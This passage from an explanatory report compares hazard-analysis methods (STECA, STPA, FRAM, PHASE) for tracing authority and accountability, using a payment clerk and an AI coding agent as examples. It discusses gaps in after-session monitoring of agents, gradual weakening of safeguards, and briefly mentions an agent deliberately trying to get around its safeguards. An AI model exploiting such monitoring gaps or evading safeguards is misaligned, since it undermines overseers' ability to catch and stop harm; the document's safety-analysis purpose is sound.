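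Late feedback is only one of the causes to check. A diagram in Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, marks many others around the control loop, including inaccurate measurements, a faulty process model and conflicting actions by another controller. Carlucci and colleagues sort the causes into four classes, which look like this for the damaged delivery:

1. **The feedback is correct but the decision is wrong.** The damage report is on the clerk's screen, but she trusts the word "matched" and releases the payment.
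2. **The feedback is wrong, late or missing.** The report arrives on Friday.
3. **The decision is right but doesn't get through.** She refuses the payment, and a software fault keeps her refusal from reaching the payment system.
4. **The decision gets through but doesn't have the expected effect.** The payment system blocks the transfer, but the supplier collects the money by direct debit.

In every case, the firm pays for damaged goods and an auditor would probably start with the clerk. Her judgement is the main thing to ask about only in the first case. In the others, the auditor should speak to whoever chose the Friday schedule, whoever maintains the payment system, or whoever agreed to the direct debit.

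The coding agent can cause the same difficulty. In the model by Carlucci and colleagues, safety staff can shut down an instance of the agent, but they might not do so until it has produced something harmful. This could happen because their approval procedure takes too long, or because the warning gets stuck or lost on its way to them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that takes place after a session ends. Where the sources give a figure, a person reviews the session roughly 30 minutes later. If such monitoring were the only check, and an agent did something harmful one hour into an eight-hour session, safety staff would hear of it about seven and a half hours later.

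STPA also produces a lot of material. Analysing the seven control actions turned up 22 unsafe control actions, for which a language model drafted about 250 possible causes. The researchers checked these, then had the model group them into 35 types. They chose not to rank the results because they had no data on how often anything happens. A firm that did the same would still need its logs to decide where to start.

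### Adapting STPA to AI: the PHASE study

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines how well it works for AI by applying it to software that warns of sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The result is a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

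PHASE keeps STPA's four steps but adapts them. It covers the loss of things such as privacy and creativity, as well as death and injury. It also adds a class of causes in which a model changes, through retraining or wider use, faster than the safeguards around it.

The most useful change for questions of authority is that a component has no fixed place in the diagram, so the diagram can show who or what actually has authority, even when this differs from the job descriptions. Officially, the sepsis software is an aid and the physician makes the final decision. But if a hospital requires physicians to act on the software's alarms, Rismani and colleagues treat the software as a controller, because it constrains what the physician can do. By the same reasoning, an analyst who drew the American bank branches would put the underwriting system above the employee who explains its refusals.

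Rismani and colleagues also argue that the method creates chains of accountability. Suppose a baby gets a wrong diagnosis after an alarm. The analyst can trace the cause to a gap in the training data, a weakness in the model, a physician who misunderstood the alarm, or some combination of these. Tracing the cause shows who had enough control to prevent the harm, but the people who collected the data may have no duty to explain themselves to the hospital or the parents. The analyst therefore has to record separately who must answer to whom and compare that record with the diagram.

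The study shows that people can apply the steps to AI systems, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so prevents harm. The lead author conducted the analyses, and the three researchers identified the benefits by reflecting on their own work. They improved the guideline after trying it with graduate students. None of the three systems was an AI agent.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to compile prompts that help analysts spot how people could lose control of an AI system. It covers a simple control loop but does not fully address multi-agent systems or controllers that combine people and AI, both of which exist even in the small invoice firm.

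### FRAM: when every part works and the whole gets weaker

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from activities, called functions. The analyst describes each function by up to six aspects: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. Two functions are connected when one depends on what the other produces. The analyst then considers what happens if several functions vary at once, each within its normal range.

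Carlucci and colleagues described the AI company with six functions:

| Function | Who performs it | Normal variation |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | A developer | From precise instructions to vague ones |
| Generate and carry out code changes | The agent | From correct code to subtle mistakes with a convincing explanation |
| Integrate the changes into the codebase | Automated checks and a human reviewer | From careful review to quick approval |
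| Monitor the agent's activity | Monitoring software and a human analyst | From accurate warnings to late or missed ones |
| Provide infrastructure and computing power | Platform engineers | Treated as stable during one task |
| Set policies, permissions and limits | The safety team, leadership, and platform and security staff | Treated as stable during one task, but not over months |

The function that sets policies regulates four of the other five, which leads to a pattern they call correlated control drift. Over weeks and months, people make choices that each seem reasonable. They grant exceptions to the permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. They keep the review requirements the same while the number of changes grows, and they don't revise the agent's instructions when a new model arrives. These choices all respond to the same pressures, such as the wish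 to work faster, tiredness with false alarms, and growing trust in the agent, so the safeguards weaken together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a harmful change has to get past three checks, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful changes, and that the misses are independent. The share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. If each check drifts until it misses 20 per cent, the share becomes 0.2³ = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000. Every check still catches four harmful changes in five, so none looks broken, but eight times as many get through. And if the checks come to miss the same changes, as many as 200 in 1,000 could get through.

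Nobody decided to accept eight times the risk. Each person who made an adjustment could probably justify it on its own to an auditor. To hold anyone accountable for the combined effect, the company would have to assign someone to monitor it, which is the kind of unassigned duty identified using STECA.

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes as output grew, which fits one part of the pattern. But the study doesn't show whether the company's other safeguards weakened too.

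Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge how far they had to depart from the standard method. FRAM requires an analyst to observe how people actually work, but the researchers had only published descriptions of how people are supposed to work. FRAM also normally treats technology as predictable, which an AI agent is not, so they dropped that assumption. Because FRAM assumes that everyone, software included, is doing their best in imperfect conditions, it is a poor fit for an agent that deliberately tries to get around its safeguards. They kept four patterns and discarded two, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

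### What each method costs and reveals

| | STECA | STPA | FRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Powers that belong to nobody | People who have the power but can't use it well or in time | Control that weakens without anyone choosing it |
| **Who answers** | Duties without an owner | Who could have prevented a particular error | Small changes with owners, and a combined effect without one |
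| **Data needed** | Policies, job descriptions, laws | The actual workflow, including its delays | Observation of the work over weeks or months |
| **Expertise needed** | Careful reading and some knowledge of control loops | Knowledge of the workflow and of the method | The same, plus access to the people doing the work |

Of the three methods, only STECA deals directly with who is responsible for what. STPA and FRAM help an analyst find out who controls an outcome, but the analyst has to add who is accountable for it. For the damaged delivery, the analyst would add the clerk, although the warehouse's reporting schedule determined what she could know.

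Consulting people takes time. For the insulin system, the PHASE study's lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, which applied STPA to a form of radiotherapy, lists unfamiliarity with the method and the time it may take among the study's limitations. The team also prioritised causes partly by how interesting the local department found them, so another hospital can't simply adopt the results.

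Carlucci and colleagues suggest using STECA, then STPA, then FRAM, although they ran the three in parallel and haven't tested the order. A small firm could reasonably stop much earlier. The invoice firm could check its policy for missing names in an afternoon and apply STPA to "release payment" alone. It probably wouldn't need a full FRAM study, because it could watch for drift by tracking a few numbers, such as how many exceptions to its payment rules are in force and how old they are.

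Carlucci and colleagues recommend that AI companies regularly disclose such figures, including how long people take to act on an alert and how much code agents write compared with the capacity to review it. Because some of these details could help an attacker, they propose that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### Whether analysts find real problems

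The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) reports that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more. In some of those comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. These cases are a good test because the answer was known in advance. But the claim comes from STPA's developers, who have an interest in the method, and finding more causes is partly a result of writing longer lists.

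Other comparisons are more mixed. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, an article on autonomous ships, describes two studies that judged STPA best at covering the most important hazards of such ships. It also describes a study that applied STPA, FRAM and two older methods to automatic car brakes and found advantages and disadvantages in all four.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022) compared STPA with two related methods. Analysts who used STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity. Reliability meant whether the same person reached the same results on a second attempt. Since analysts didn't reliably reproduce their own results, there is little reason to expect two different analysts to agree closely.

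Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts could plausibly draw different diagrams and find different hazards from the same documents. They present their analysis as one defensible application of the methods, which they say make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but don't eliminate them. Their use of a language model to suggest causes may have skewed which causes they considered.

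Having several people do the analysis seems to help. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals performed poorly with a related method, but that validity improved significantly when the researchers pooled their analyses. This is plausible because if three people each independently find half of the real problems, together they find about 88 per cent (1 − 0.5³). Their false alarms also add up, though experts who examined the false alarms in that study thought some might be credible risks.

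Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, describes a general lack of evidence on the reliability and validity of such methods. None of these comparisons tested STECA, and none involved an AI agent. Carlucci and colleagues didn't have the internal data needed to confirm that any of the hazards they found occurs at a real company.

A firm can at least check its findings against its own records. The invoice firm could take last year's damage reports, say 60, and compare the date the clerk received each one with the payment date. If 15 arrived after payment, the late feedback is a real problem, and the value of those 15 invoices shows roughly how much money was at risk. If none did, perhaps because suppliers usually send their invoices two weeks after the goods, the diagram is still right about the delay, but the firm has more urgent things to fix.
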